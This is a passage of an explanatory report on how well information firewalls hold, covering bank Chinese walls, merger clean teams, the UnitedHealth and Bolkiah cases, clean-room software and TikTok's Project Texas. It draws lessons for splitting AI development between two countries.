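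The draft also tests for leaks in particular groups and during crises, when information is worth more. It covers the start of the Covid pandemic, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the Hamas attack of October 2023, and reports no leaks in any of them. For dealers and their sister funds, though, the crisis estimate is so imprecise that a rise of a full standard deviation could have gone undetected. Two other results don't fit the draft's statement that it found no sharing, regardless of what the firms specialized in. Where the dealer and its sister fund both did an above-average share of their business in currency swaps, the fund's trading rose by 1.95 standard deviations after the dealer's large trades, and the dealer's rose by 0.45 after the fund's. Both results are statistically significant, but they may be accidents, since a few of many comparisons will look significant by chance. The draft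 also prints an identical standard error for a different group elsewhere, which suggests a copying mistake.

### What happened in 2018

The draft of *China Walls* used data starting in January 2019. The later version covers 25 million trades from 2018 to 2024 and reaches a different conclusion about the past. It focuses on July 2018, when the SEC tightened its enforcement of the walls around broker-dealers. Nathan (2026), one of the three researchers, reports that the *Journal of Financial Economics* accepted the paper on 29 September 2026.

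Before that month, dealers shared information with both their sister funds and connected funds, according to the summary on Nathan's website. Afterwards they stopped sharing with the sister funds but continued with the connected ones. The tighter enforcement eliminated 99.0 percent of the profits that sister funds had been making on days when their dealer probably had valuable information. The absence of leaks reported in 2024 is therefore a finding about walls under strict enforcement, since the same kind of wall had been leaking a few months earlier.

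This is much better evidence than the draft had. The draft's argument that dealers would leak without a wall had to rely on a comparison with pairs of funds, which resemble each other more and may have more use for each other's information. The new version compares dealers and their sister funds with themselves at an earlier date. The profit figure also helps with a weakness of the volume measure, because a fund that used a tip to replace a planned trade with a better one might not trade more than usual, but it would earn more.

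The period before the change is short, at most about half a year, and something else might have happened in the same months. A general change in the currency market is an unlikely explanation, because it should also have affected the connected funds, which continued to receive information. The banks might have learned to hide their leaks by waiting more than a week to act on them, but information about exchange rates would be worth little by then.

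On 23 July 2018, the SEC settled charges against a broker-dealer for failing to maintain and enforce adequate procedures to prevent the misuse of inside information, according to JD Supra's *Recent SEC Enforcement Actions*.

### Why the studies disagree

Lee and colleagues originally pointed to the reforms that followed the 2008 crisis. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and its rules strengthened the walls around dealers and investment advisers in US banking groups. Typical measures now include separate entrances and lifts, soundproof partitions, waiting periods for employees who move across the wall, and monitoring of business emails. An executive who oversees both sides must stay out of any decision where confidential information is relevant. Nearly all the studies that found leaks used data from before these rules took full effect. The German data run from 2012 to 2017, when the US was still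 phasing them in.

The reforms can't be the whole explanation. Dealers were still sharing information with their sister funds in early 2018, eight years after Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act. That July, the SEC began enforcing the rules more strictly. The German study also fits this account only loosely, since European governments had chosen a softer approach than the American one. The act's Volcker Rule bars US banks from most trading for their own profit, which removes one of the units that could use leaked information. The EU left such traders in place and relied on walls to keep information from them.

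Differences between markets probably matter too. Information about a client's currency order loses its value within days, whereas a merger secret can be worth 20 percent of a company's share price, so a wall that withstands many small temptations may still fail when the potential gain is large. The German and merger studies also tested different walls, those around lending and advisory departments, whose secrets a bank's risk managers and senior executives may need to know. The shekel results provide little evidence about whether those walls now work.

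Some of the earlier estimates may be too high because of their methods. In the shekel data, sister funds that shared an outside dealer reacted by 3.15 standard deviations, compared with 1.80 for those that didn't. A study that ignored shared dealers would have attributed the whole reaction to sharing within the bank. This is less of a worry for the German study, which was designed to separate private information from expertise.

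Enforcement is the most convincing of these explanations, because the shekel study observed the change within one market and with one method. The study suggests that an organizational firewall can work even when both sides have the same owner and would profit from sharing. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because every banking group in the sample did business in the United States, where a single regulator could punish it whichever side of the wall had leaked. In segregated AI development, each government could fully inspect only the unit on its own territory, and might itself want the leak.

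The rules stopped information from passing between units of the same bank, but the dealers continued to share information with outside funds through their client relationships. Two AI units kept strictly apart could likewise learn about each other's methods if both worked with the same cloud provider, consultant or university laboratory.

### What made the test possible, and what AI lacks

The shekel study depended on records that the Bank of Israel, the country's central bank, collected for purposes unrelated to walls. They included names, amounts and times for nearly every trade. Israeli regulators don't enforce these walls, so banks didn't incriminate themselves by reporting trades that were inconsistent with them. Nobody holds comparable records of AI research. The closest equivalents are logs of training runs and the computing power they used, which the company or its cloud provider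 keeps. A government could require companies to report these logs, but a company that knew their purpose would have a reason to leave things out.

The second advantage was speed. A fund that reacts on the same day as its sister dealer has had little time to reach the same view independently. An AI unit that learned of a better training method might need months to test it and train a new model, and by then it could plausibly have discovered the method itself. Suppose the unit would certainly adopt the method if it leaked. If the unit had only a 1 percent chance of finding the method independently in the time available, the fact that it adopted the method would multiply the odds of a leak by 100. If the chance were 50 percent, the odds would only double, which is too little to support an accusation.

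Currency markets also supply far more data than AI development does. The dealer-to-fund test used about 33,000 pairings of a large trade with a fund, and its margin of error was still wide. A company developing frontier AI releases only a few major models a year. It can be compared with only a handful of close competitors, whose researchers read the same papers and come from the same hiring pool. Outsiders could still look for signs that one unit was progressing suspiciously fast, but they would probably catch only large and repeated transfers.

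Leaks that save effort are even harder to detect. The shekel study looked for additional trading, but an AI unit warned that an idea had failed would not run the experiment.

The 2018 trades, made before the wall worked, showed what sharing between dealers and sister funds looked like in this market, so its absence from later trades was evidence that the wall was working. A company that planned to split its AI research between two countries could take a similar baseline by recording, before the split, how long a method discovered by one team usually took to appear in the other team's work. If that delay did not grow after the split, the governments would have reason to doubt the barrier.

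## Merger clean teams and court-ordered firewalls

Companies planning to merge need to know a lot about each other before they can agree on a price, but many are direct competitors until the deal closes. Lawyers manage this problem with a clean team, which disbands after a few months. After some mergers, the combined company also promises a permanent firewall between two of its businesses. Both arrangements leave more evidence than bank walls do, because regulators challenge them in court and witnesses have to answer questions about them under oath.

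### How a clean team works

Suppose two makers of industrial valves, A and B, want to merge, and A's directors want to know whether the merger would save $50 million a year. To find out, someone has to compare the two companies' suppliers, customers and prices line by line. If A's sales director did this and the deal fell through, she would know what price she had to beat to win each of B's customers.

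The companies therefore begin by choosing people who can't use what they learn. According to a summary of US guidance on JD Supra, this rules out anyone involved in pricing or sales, and outside lawyers should vet each team member. Many teams consist largely of consultants or include employees about to retire.

The team then receives the sensitive files. Hughes Hubbard's *Avoiding Antitrust Pitfalls During Pre-Merger Negotiations and Due Diligence*, a law firm's account of the Federal Trade Commission's advice, lists what counts as sensitive: current and future prices, costs, strategic plans, future products, expansion plans and information about individual customers. Members must store these files where colleagues outside the team cannot open them.

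The team then sends its aggregated findings through a lawyer to the people deciding on the merger, according to a second summary on JD Supra. A's directors might learn that joint purchasing would save $30 million to $40 million, but not what B pays for steel.

The lawyer's review matters because an average can reveal the individual numbers used to calculate it. If the team reports that B charges its three largest customers $50 per valve on average, A's sales staff who already know that two of them pay $45 and $52 can work out that the third pays $53. The lawyer would have to combine more customers or report a range.

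If the merger closes, the two companies no longer need the barrier. If it fails, the team deletes the files, and the FTC advises following up to check that it has. Clean-team agreements commonly also keep members out of pricing and sales jobs for some months afterwards, because members still remember what they saw, and most of the prices will be out of date by the end of that period.

Each company has good reason to enforce these rules against the other. WilmerHale's *Pre-Merger Information Sharing* (2018) reports the FTC's view that merging competitors must keep competing in the short term and be able to continue if the deal falls through. Until closing, A and B have different owners, and B's owners would lose money if A used B's price list. Two units of one bank lack this incentive to police each other. A clean team also requires only a few dozen people to keep information confidential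 for a limited time. Segregated AI development would require hundreds or thousands of people to do so indefinitely, and a training method can stay useful much longer than a price.

### When information flowed too early

A seller may stop guarding its secrets once it believes the sale is certain. In July 2021 Verdun Oil agreed to buy EP Energy, a crude oil producer in Utah and Texas, for about $1.4 billion. Verdun and its sister company XCL Resources competed with EP. US law required all three to stay independent until regulators had reviewed the merger. Taking control before then is called gun jumping.

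The complaint in the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. XCL Resources Holdings, LLC* (2025) alleges that XCL and Verdun took control of much of EP's business on the day they signed. EP needed their approval for any operation expected to cost more than $250,000. XCL stopped EP's new drilling for about three weeks, which contributed to EP running short of oil that autumn. XCL and EP then worked together to supply EP's customers, and EP's staff gave XCL details of customer contracts, volumes and prices. Verdun noticed that the prices in some of EP's Texas contracts were below market and told EP to raise them, which it did.

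XCL also received site designs and daily production reports. Baker McKenzie's *FTC imposes first gun-jumping penalty in 25 years in a record amount* quotes a longer list from the complaint that includes business plans, vendor contracts and surveying information. EP had a data room, the usual secure store for merger documents. But according to the complaint, as quoted in Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Secures $5.68M HSR Gun-Jumping Penalty from 2021 Deal*, EP made "no effort" to limit who at XCL and Verdun could use the contents.

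EP had little reason to resist, because the purchase agreement made XCL and Verdun liable for the consequences of the delays they caused, and EP's owners were expecting $1.4 billion. The conduct lasted 94 days, until the companies amended the agreement in October 2021. In January 2025 they agreed to pay $5.68 million to settle the case, half of it from EP. The FTC called this the largest penalty ever imposed for gun jumping in the United States. It comes to about $60,000 for each day of the conduct, or 0.4 percent of the purchase price.

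The penalty was for XCL taking control of EP before the law allowed it, and the exchange of information was part of the evidence. The case was unusually easy to prove because the purchase agreement itself gave XCL its powers over EP, and on the day of signing an EP executive emailed XCL to confirm that EP would shut down its planned operations. The FTC was also already reviewing the merger, so it had reason to request documents.

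Other cases involved exchanges that left records. Gibson Dunn (2025) mentions a $3.5 million gun-jumping settlement with Legends Hospitality from a few months earlier. Jones Day (2018) describes two makers of aluminum tubes that exchanged current and future prices for individual customers while negotiating a merger. The FTC considered this especially harmful because the two companies competed in two markets with few other suppliers.

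These cases can't establish a failure rate. Companies notify US regulators of roughly two thousand mergers a year, and only a handful have led to penalties for gun jumping. The number of penalties would be small whether clean teams nearly always work or regulators find only the leaks that someone wrote down.

### Firewalls that outlast the merger

Regulators face a different problem when a company buys a supplier that also serves its rivals, because the supplier has information about those rivals that its new owner would like to have. In 2010, for example, the FTC let Coca-Cola and PepsiCo buy bottling companies that also handled drinks for Dr Pepper, on condition that they kept Dr Pepper's commercial plans away from the staff who competed with it. Such a firewall is called a conduct condition because it restricts what the merged company does. Regulators can instead make the company sell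 one of the businesses, so that the two no longer share an owner.

The FTC (2017) reviewed the remedies it had imposed on mergers between 2006 and 2012 and found that the vast majority protected or restored competition. Sales of complete, ongoing businesses did particularly well. The study included only a few mergers between companies and their suppliers, where firewalls are most common, and the FTC rated those remedies successful too. This is mildly encouraging, but the FTC was evaluating its own remedies, and it judged them by competition in the market. A firewall could leak regularly without any company losing enough business to affect the study's findings.

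### Why the government distrusted UnitedHealth's firewall

UnitedHealth Group owns UnitedHealthcare, the largest commercial health insurer in the United States, and Optum, a services business. In 2021 it agreed to buy Change Healthcare for about $13 billion. Change ran the country's largest clearinghouse for medical claims, an electronic network that carries bills from doctors to insurers and payments back. More than half of all commercial medical claims passed through it, including those of UnitedHealthcare's rivals. An insurer could use a rival's claims to learn what discounts the rival had negotiated and how it decided which treatments to pay for.

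The Justice Department and two states sued to stop the merger. They argued that Optum would give UnitedHealthcare its rivals' data, or insights drawn from it. UnitedHealth replied that its firewall prohibited this. In May 2022, less than three months before the trial, it issued a new policy that barred Optum and Change from disclosing customers' sensitive information to any UnitedHealth business that competed with those customers.

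Government lawyers pointed out that UnitedHealth could change this policy at any time, because it had offered neither a court order nor independent oversight. The company's own lawyers would interpret the unclear parts and could grant exceptions. The policy covered employees of Change and of Optum's data business, but not UnitedHealth's chief executive, who oversaw both. SEC examiners had found the same weakness in the banks whose executives oversaw both sides of the wall. The company would check twice a year who had access to which computer systems, but this would not detect what employees told each other.

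UnitedHealth also regularly moved managers between its businesses. In an unrelated lawsuit, it had argued that employees "cannot unlearn" a subsidiary's pricing strategies. The government also pointed to a contract with an Optum customer that was worried Optum would pass the customer's data to UnitedHealthcare. UnitedHealth agreed to pay compensation only if the customer could prove that Optum had disclosed the data intentionally, and either in writing or by electronic transfer, which excluded anything disclosed in conversation.

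The government also presented evidence that the existing barriers had failed. UnitedHealthcare employees could open competitors' data and had copied some of it into their own case-tracking system. Optum had relied on people signing a promise not to look at data they shouldn't see. One employee called this worthless without a technical block. Staff knew about the problem by December 2021 but had not dealt with it three months later. For one claims database, the company had no access logs from before May 2021, so nobody could establish who had used it before then.

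The government's argument did not depend on these incidents. Its economist, Gautam Gowrisankaran, assumed that UnitedHealth would obey the law and its own policy. Change had broad rights to reuse claims data after removing patients' identities, and the government believed that UnitedHealth could use those rights to study its rivals without breaking any rule. The government thought the firewall had been written to allow this.

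### Why the judge believed it would hold

Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected these arguments in *United States of America v. UnitedHealth Group Incorporated* (2022). He accepted that UnitedHealth had some incentive to give its insurer, UnitedHealthcare, valuable information about rivals, but found that it had a stronger incentive to protect the data. Customers outside the group had brought Optum about $63 billion in revenue the year before, all of which would be at risk if they stopped trusting Optum with their data. Three of the five largest outside customers of Optum's data business were among UnitedHealthcare's main competitors.

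Nichols also relied on the company's history. It had prohibited this kind of sharing since 2007, and Optum already held a good deal of sensitive data from rival insurers. He treated those years as a natural experiment and found no evidence that Optum had ever passed the data on. Senior executives testified that they never would. When Nichols asked what would happen if staff were told to share data, the chief privacy officer, Peter Dumont, said many would quit. Many customers had a contractual right to audit Optum's protections, and one competitor had written that it was "highly confident and convinced" that Optum would not share its data. No rival insurer testified against the firewall.

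Nichols wrote in his opinion that the evidence did not show a single breach, and cited Dumont's testimony that he knew of no UnitedHealthcare employee who had accessed the data of Optum's outside customers. Later that afternoon, government lawyers questioned Dumont about the employees who had copied competitors' data. Nichols did not mention that incident in his discussion of the firewall. He may have thought it too minor or too different from deliberate sharing to matter, but it weakens the claim of a clean record.

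The natural experiment also took place under easier conditions than the merger would create. Optum had reuse rights to at most 4.2 percent of the claims data passing through its own clearinghouse, compared with around 50 percent at Change. Optum had more to lose and less to gain from sharing most of its clearinghouse's data than it would after the merger.

The $63 billion in revenue is the strongest part of the ruling, but the risk of losing it deters sharing only if customers would find out. Gowrisankaran argued that they never would, so the cost of using the data would be negligible. Nichols dismissed this as speculation. If all of the revenue was at stake but the chance of discovery was 1 percent, the expected loss would be $630 million in revenue and much less in profit. Neither side gave the court a reliable estimate of that chance, so the outcome depended on the burden of proof. The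 government had to show that misuse was likely and that it would substantially reduce competition, so Nichols could rule against it without deciding that leaks would never happen.

He also did not order UnitedHealth to keep the firewall, so the data remained protected by a policy that the company could amend. He did order it to sell ClaimsXten, Change's software for checking claims, because Optum sold a competing product.

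The government appealed (Rooney, Powell and colleagues, 2022, *DOJ Appeals Loss to UHG/Change*), but the merger had already closed, and the government dropped the appeal in 2023. No higher court reviewed the reasoning. In February 2024 criminals broke into Change's systems and stole a huge number of medical records. They were outsiders, so the attack is not evidence about what information passes between Optum and UnitedHealthcare.

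An AI company with units in two countries could make much the same case to each government, and its executives could sincerely testify that they would never allow a leak. Optum's customers could leave if they became suspicious, and some could audit its protections. A government can also withdraw the company's permission to operate, but it may have no right to inspect the unit abroad.

### A test that puts the burden on the firm

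English courts are much more suspicious of some firewalls. In *Bolkiah v KPMG* (1999), the accounting firm KPMG had helped Prince Jefri Bolkiah, a brother of the Sultan of Brunei, with a private lawsuit and learned a great deal about his finances. Brunei's state investment agency, which he had formerly chaired, then hired KPMG to find out what had happened to some of its money. KPMG put different staff on the new job and set up a Chinese wall around them. The prince asked the courts to stop the firm from doing the work.

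The House of Lords, then the highest court in the country, ruled in his favour. A former client must show that the firm holds confidential information that could be relevant to the new work and used against him. The firm must then show there is no real risk of disclosure. Even a small risk counts if it is more than theoretical. KPMG failed this test. It had built the wall for this one job, inside a single department whose members were used to working together. Lord Millett, who gave the leading judgment, thought an effective wall should be an established part of a firm's structure and should not depend on sworn assurances from staff.

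| | *UnitedHealth* (2022) | *Bolkiah* (1999) |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to prove the point | The government | The firm |
| What they had to prove | Misuse was likely and would substantially reduce competition | No real risk of disclosure |
| Age of the barrier | General policy from 2007, specific policy from 2022 | New, made for one job |
| Weight of staff assurances | Considerable | Little |
| Result | Merger allowed | Firm barred from the work |

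The two courts answered different legal questions, one about market competition and the other about a duty to a former client. Still, UnitedHealth would probably have struggled under the English test because its specific policy was new, its managers moved between businesses, and much of its evidence came from its own executives.

Governments could apply the stricter test to AI by refusing permission until the company proves that its barrier works, so they would not have to catch a leak. But an honest company might also fail the test. A venture created to satisfy two governments would have a new barrier and researchers who already knew each other's methods.

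### Clean-room software

Software companies can produce evidence that they wrote their code independently as they work. Copyright law forbids copying another company's code but allows a programmer to write similar code without having seen the original. In the 1980s, companies that wanted to build IBM-compatible computers had to reproduce the behaviour of IBM's built-in startup software. Phoenix Technologies did this with a clean room. One group of engineers studied IBM's software and wrote a description of what it did. A second group, who had never seen IBM's code, wrote a new program from that description.

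Lawyers usually check everything that passes between the two groups and keep a copy. The company also records who joined each group and what they had seen before joining. If the original developer later sues over similar code, the company can use these records to argue that its programmers wrote theirs independently.

Such evidence helped decide a dispute between the chipmakers NEC and Intel in 1989. Intel accused NEC of copying its microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. NEC had an engineer write a new version under clean-room conditions, without access to Intel's code, and it resembled Intel's code in some of the same places as NEC's disputed microcode. The judge took this as strong evidence that the similarities came from the constraints of the task.

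AI companies could use similar records to help show whether a discovery was independent. If one unit adopted a training method soon after the other had found it, dated notes and logs of failed experiments could show how it developed the method. Governments could also give a third group the same problem and see whether it found the same method. But the records would come from the company under suspicion, and a researcher who had received a tip could run a few unnecessary experiments to make the discovery look gradual.

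A clean room is also designed to let ideas through. The first group tells the second what the program does, which is lawful because copyright protects the code and not the idea behind it. Segregated AI development often has to keep the idea itself secret. The short description of reinforcement learning from human feedback contains no code, so a copyright lawyer would have no reason to block it.

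## TikTok: Project Texas and the 2026 joint venture

TikTok, the short-video app, has about 170 million users in the United States. Until January 2026, its American business belonged to ByteDance, a Chinese company. US officials worried that the Chinese government would use ByteDance to collect data on Americans and to influence what they watched. Chinese law requires ByteDance to help with intelligence work and to give the state access to private data it holds. TikTok responded with Project Texas, a firewall between its US operations and the rest of the company. In 2024, TikTok said it had spent more than $2 billion on the project.

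The US government rejected Project Texas and passed a law to force a sale. In January 2026 it accepted a joint venture that kept many of the same safeguards. TikTok is probably the closest public parallel to segregated AI development. The firewall had to satisfy one government while TikTok's owner answered to a rival one, and engineers on the other side of the firewall continued to develop the product, a machine-learning system.

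### What TikTok proposed

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign takeovers, began questioning ByteDance in 2019. In August 2020 it concluded that TikTok could not do enough to remove the security risk, and President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell its US assets. TikTok sued. After Joe Biden took office, the two sides put the case on hold and negotiated a security agreement. *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024), a D.C. Circuit appeals court ruling on a later law, outlines TikTok's final offer, made in August 2022.

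The offer depended on a subsidiary called TikTok U.S. Data Security (USDS), which TikTok had created that July. USDS would employ everyone who could see Americans' private data, work on the app's internal systems or moderate what Americans posted. CFIUS would set the hiring rules and could reject any candidate, according to *Has TikTok Implemented Project Texas?* (Perault, 2024). Only US citizens and permanent residents could work there. TikTok would nominate an independent board for CFIUS to review, and the board would report to CFIUS instead of ByteDance.

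Oracle, a software company based in Texas, would run the US version of the app in its cloud and monitor all data going in or out. When ByteDance's engineers changed the app, Oracle and USDS would inspect the source code, and only USDS staff could install the new version. Oracle would warn the government about anything suspicious. In some circumstances the government could order TikTok to shut down in the United States.

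The agreement divided data about American users into three classes. ByteDance could see protected data, such as passwords and private messages, only under special access rules. TikTok could freely send ByteDance public data, such as posted videos, and what the agreement called excepted data. Excepted data included encrypted phone numbers and email addresses, other specified fields, and anything users had authorized TikTok to share with its affiliates. This class could have been large, since few people read the terms they accept.

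A global app can't avoid some exceptions. TikTok has to send data across the barrier when a user in France likes an American's video, or when an American deletes a video that people in France have already watched. TikTok said that CFIUS had agreed to these flows.

Project Texas did not try to separate the app's development. ByteDance's engineers in China would keep writing much of the code, including parts of the recommendation engine, which chooses the videos each user sees. USDS could refuse a new version, but it did not have the engineers to write its own.

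### How much of it TikTok built

TikTok started building Project Texas without waiting for an agreement. In May 2024 the two executives who ran USDS described its progress to Perault. His article relies entirely on their account, and TikTok helped fund his research centre.

USDS had grown from about 700 employees in January 2023 to more than 2,000 and worked in separate premises. Every American user connected to a version of TikTok on Oracle's servers. USDS staff installed all updates, and only they trained algorithms on protected American data. Oracle could stop all data flows, which would make the app useless in the United States.

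Other parts were unfinished. TikTok had not yet deleted all the older American data from its foreign servers, and an auditor was still checking the deletions. A planned layer of software around the app, which would have given Oracle another way to monitor it, was not ready. USDS did not yet have its own complete human resources department.

The largest gaps were in outside control. TikTok had nominated directors for the independent board, but the government had not approved them. Two of the six planned outside monitors could not start because their job was to check compliance with an agreement that did not exist. The government also had not agreed to receive Oracle's warnings.

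The parts of Project Texas that would have given outsiders real power therefore never operated. There is no record of how an independent board would have handled an order from ByteDance, or whether officials would have acted on a warning from Oracle. Oracle, which TikTok was paying for cloud services, did most of the ongoing checks.

### What leaked, and when

Many of the reported leaks happened before the firewall existed, so they show why TikTok needed one but are little evidence of whether it worked. BuzzFeed News' *Inside Project Texas, TikTok's Big Answer To US Lawmakers' China Fears*, published in early 2022, drew on interviews with 19 current and former employees. At that time, the team in charge of American data reported to US managers, who reported to a ByteDance executive in China. Some employees said their managers announced product decisions after they had "talked to Beijing".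 Ten did not know who their managers, or their managers' managers, reported to. TikTok replied that its chief executive had full autonomy over its operations.

In June 2022 the same outlet reported on leaked recordings from more than 80 internal meetings. In them, nine employees made statements indicating that engineers in China had access to American data between September 2021 and January 2022, before USDS existed. On the day of the report, TikTok announced that it was now sending all American traffic through Oracle's cloud.

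A more serious incident occurred in the summer of 2022, as TikTok was setting up USDS. ByteDance employees obtained data on journalists who had written about the company, hoping to find out who was leaking to them. ByteDance admitted this in December and said it had dismissed the employees responsible. They had searched for the data deliberately, thinking it would help their employer, which differs from careless sharing between engineers.

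Sternlicht (2024), in *TikTok's effort to wall off U.S. user data*, describes a leak through ordinary office software. Her sources were Patrick Spaulding Ryan, who led TikTok's security compliance work until June 2022, and an unnamed employee who left in early 2023. TikTok's staff used Lark, a ByteDance system for messages and documents. The US data team had its own version of Lark on Oracle's American servers but rarely used it, because colleagues elsewhere in TikTok couldn't access it. The team instead worked in the shared version, Feishu, which both sources said ByteDance ran in China. Employees routinely put user data into the company's shared systems when testing products or fixing faults.

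Ryan also worried about the project-management software, although he could not identify any specific American data that had passed through it. Feishu's privacy policy allows the company to share data when doing so is directly related to national security. ByteDance told BuzzFeed News that the Chinese government had never asked for TikTok employees' communications from either system.

Ryan left a month before TikTok created USDS, so he must have been describing an earlier version of the US data team. The other employee left around the time TikTok says it finished the secure servers. Their accounts therefore describe a firewall under construction. TikTok called the report inaccurate but gave inconsistent dates for the work. In May 2023 it said it was still moving American data. Its policy team later said the secure environment had been complete since January 2023. A spokesperson then told Sternlicht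 that only the servers were complete by January, and that TikTok was still isolating the data. Without a firm completion date, a company can claim that any leak happened before the barrier was ready.

The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2024 that data was leaking through the firewall, which was more developed by then. According to its sources, managers sometimes told USDS employees to share data with ByteDance staff outside the approved channels, and this data sometimes included users' email addresses and birth dates. ByteDance also updated the algorithm so often that USDS employees struggled to check every change. If this is accurate, it is the most damaging evidence against Project Texas, because managers were telling employees to bypass the rules when USDS was already 18 months old.

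Some staff thought parts of the separation were real. TikTok's content moderation team told BuzzFeed News that it had less contact with Beijing than other teams and clearer reporting lines. Moderators apply written rules to individual videos, so they probably need less help from ByteDance's engineers than people who fix software do. Sternlicht also notes that there is no evidence that Chinese officials used TikTok's data to spy on Americans, though if they had, outsiders would have little chance of finding out.

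The US data team had a secure messaging system, but people stopped using it because the colleagues they needed were on Lark. This is a warning for AI companies, because two AI units that jointly maintained a product would face the same inconvenience every day.

### Project Clover and the Irish decision

TikTok announced a similar plan for Europe, Project Clover, in 2023. It included European data centres, controls on access from abroad and outside monitoring by NCC Group, a British security company.

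In May 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises TikTok for the European Union, fined the company €530 million, mostly for letting staff in China access European users' data remotely. EU law allows such access only if the data remain as well protected as they would be in Europe. The commission found that TikTok had not shown that it met this standard, partly because the company had not properly assessed what Chinese law lets the authorities demand.

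During the inquiry, TikTok said that it did not store European users' data on servers in China. In April 2025 it told the commission that this was wrong. It had discovered in February that some data was stored there, and it said it had since deleted it. The commission opened a second inquiry that July.

TikTok said it would appeal the fine, arguing that the decision concerned a period before Project Clover and that it had never received a request from the Chinese authorities for European users' data. It also credited Project Clover's monitoring with finding the data in China, which is some evidence that the new monitoring worked. But for years TikTok had given a regulator false information about where its data were stored, apparently without knowing it. The executives of an AI company could make the same mistake about where a copy of some training code is stored.

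### Why the US government said no

According to the D.C. Circuit, the Biden administration rejected the agreement because some American data would still reach China and ByteDance could still exert control over TikTok's US operations. Officials also did not trust ByteDance or USDS to comply in good faith, and they lacked the access and staff to check compliance.

David Newman, a Justice Department official, said in a court declaration that TikTok's source code had about two billion lines and that Oracle expected to need three years to review it. Markey (2026), a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, repeated both figures in a letter to the joint venture. Oracle would have to review about 1.8 million lines a day to finish in that time, while ByteDance continued to change the code. AI tools could now do much of that reading faster.

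Newman also argued that no review could establish how people would use the software. TikTok's staff can promote or suppress videos, and do so for ordinary commercial reasons, such as drawing attention to the World Cup. They could use the same feature to hide videos about China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. An inspector who found the feature in the code would learn only that TikTok can promote or suppress videos, which TikTok already admits.

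Urgent updates create another problem. Markey imagines ByteDance hiding a malicious change in a fix for a serious security flaw. USDS would then have to either install the fix before anyone had checked it properly or leave users exposed until the check was finished. An AI unit that depended on a foreign partner for software would face the same choice.

Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act in April 2024. It banned TikTok from American app stores and hosting services unless ByteDance sold the US business. The buyer could not have an "operational relationship" with ByteDance, which ruled out cooperating on the recommendation algorithm or agreeing to share data. TikTok challenged the law on free speech grounds and offered Project Texas as a less drastic alternative.

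The D.C. Circuit upheld the law in December 2024 under strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. The judges held that the government could act on the risk that China would manipulate what Americans saw on TikTok, even though the government had not shown that China had done so. They also declined to second-guess officials who said they could neither trust ByteDance nor monitor it adequately.

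The Supreme Court unanimously agreed in January 2025, though it applied a less demanding test and relied only on the danger to users' data. The justices concluded that the law was not "substantially broader than necessary" (quoted in Ballou 2026, *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend*). They treated the proposed security agreement as one of several alternatives that the government was free to reject.

Neither court found that Project Texas had leaked. The judges deferred to officials' predictions because national security was at stake, whereas in the UnitedHealth case the government had to prove that a firewall would fail, and it lost. TikTok could not win by showing that its safeguards were good if officials did not trust the company operating them.

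### The joint venture

President Trump returned to office the day after the law took effect and repeatedly postponed its enforcement. On 22 January 2026 a new company, the TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over protecting American users' data and moderating what they posted. The company said in its announcement that it was built on the existing USDS organization. Will Farrell, who had helped run USDS, became its chief security officer.

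| | Project Texas, as proposed | Joint venture |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the US unit | ByteDance | ByteDance 19.9%; Silver Lake, Oracle and MGX 15% each; other investors 35.1% |
| Board | Independent directors, reviewed by CFIUS | Seven directors, most of them American, including the chief executive of TikTok's global business |
| American users' data | In Oracle's cloud, with listed exceptions | In Oracle's cloud; no exceptions listed in the announcement |
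| Recommendation algorithm | ByteDance develops it; Oracle inspects it | ByteDance owns and licenses it; the venture retrains it and inspects the code with Oracle's help |
| Commercial work | Marketing stays outside USDS | ByteDance's US companies run advertising, marketing and e-commerce |
| Government powers | Approve managers, reject new staff, order a shutdown | None in the announcement |

In *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, Gordon (2026) considers ownership the key difference between the two plans. ByteDance remains the largest single shareholder, but other shareholders hold about 80 percent. He also cites a Bloomberg report that the venture may pay ByteDance up to half of its US profits for the algorithm. If it does, ByteDance would earn much more from American users than its 19.9 percent stake suggests.

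The licence also reflects China's interests. In 2020 the Chinese government classified TikTok's algorithm as a sensitive technology, so ByteDance would have needed Beijing's approval to sell it. With a licence, ByteDance could keep the technology while American investors took control of the company that uses it. Governments might well choose the same compromise for AI, with one country keeping ownership of a model and a local company in the other operating it.

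The venture says it will retrain the algorithm on American users' data, which could remove a bias that came from earlier training. But the recommendation engine first selects a pool of candidate videos and then uses machine-learning models to rank them. If a rule in the code keeps certain videos out of the pool, retraining the ranking models will not bring them back.

For this reason, Markey asked in May 2026 whether ByteDance's licence covered the functions that choose the candidates, and how much of the system the venture would retrain. He also asked whether ByteDance had handed over a single copy of the code or would stay involved, and what data would flow back to it. He requested replies by 18 June.

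On the same day, Markey (2026) wrote to Oracle, which he said had refused repeated requests to brief his staff. Under Project Texas, Oracle was a paid supplier checking its customer. It now also owns 15 percent of the company it helps to check, and one of its executives sits on the board. Oracle could lose its customer and the value of its investment if ByteDance were found to still have too much influence.

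The Atlantic Council's *TikTok’s new ownership structure doesn’t solve security concerns for Americans* argues that ByteDance's continued ownership of the algorithm could allow Chinese influence over its development, depending on the licence terms. Such influence would probably be subtle and hard to distinguish from the normal behaviour of a system learning from new data. The think tank also considers TikTok less important than many politicians do, because China can buy similar data about Americans from commercial brokers and run propaganda on other platforms.

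### Whether the venture is independent

In July 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the American app no longer belonged to ByteDance for the purposes of a 2022 law. That law had banned TikTok, and any successor "developed or provided" by ByteDance or a company it owned, from federal employees' work devices. *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), by the department's Office of Legal Counsel, interprets "owned" as having a controlling stake, noting that people don't say an investor owns Meta because it holds some of Meta's shares. It also cites the 2024 law's 20 percent limit on foreign ownership and argues that a minority shareholder could not change the venture's security policies.

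Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) mocked this reading of "owned". In August the administration withdrew its guidance against TikTok, and *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026) told federal agencies that their staff could use it on government devices.

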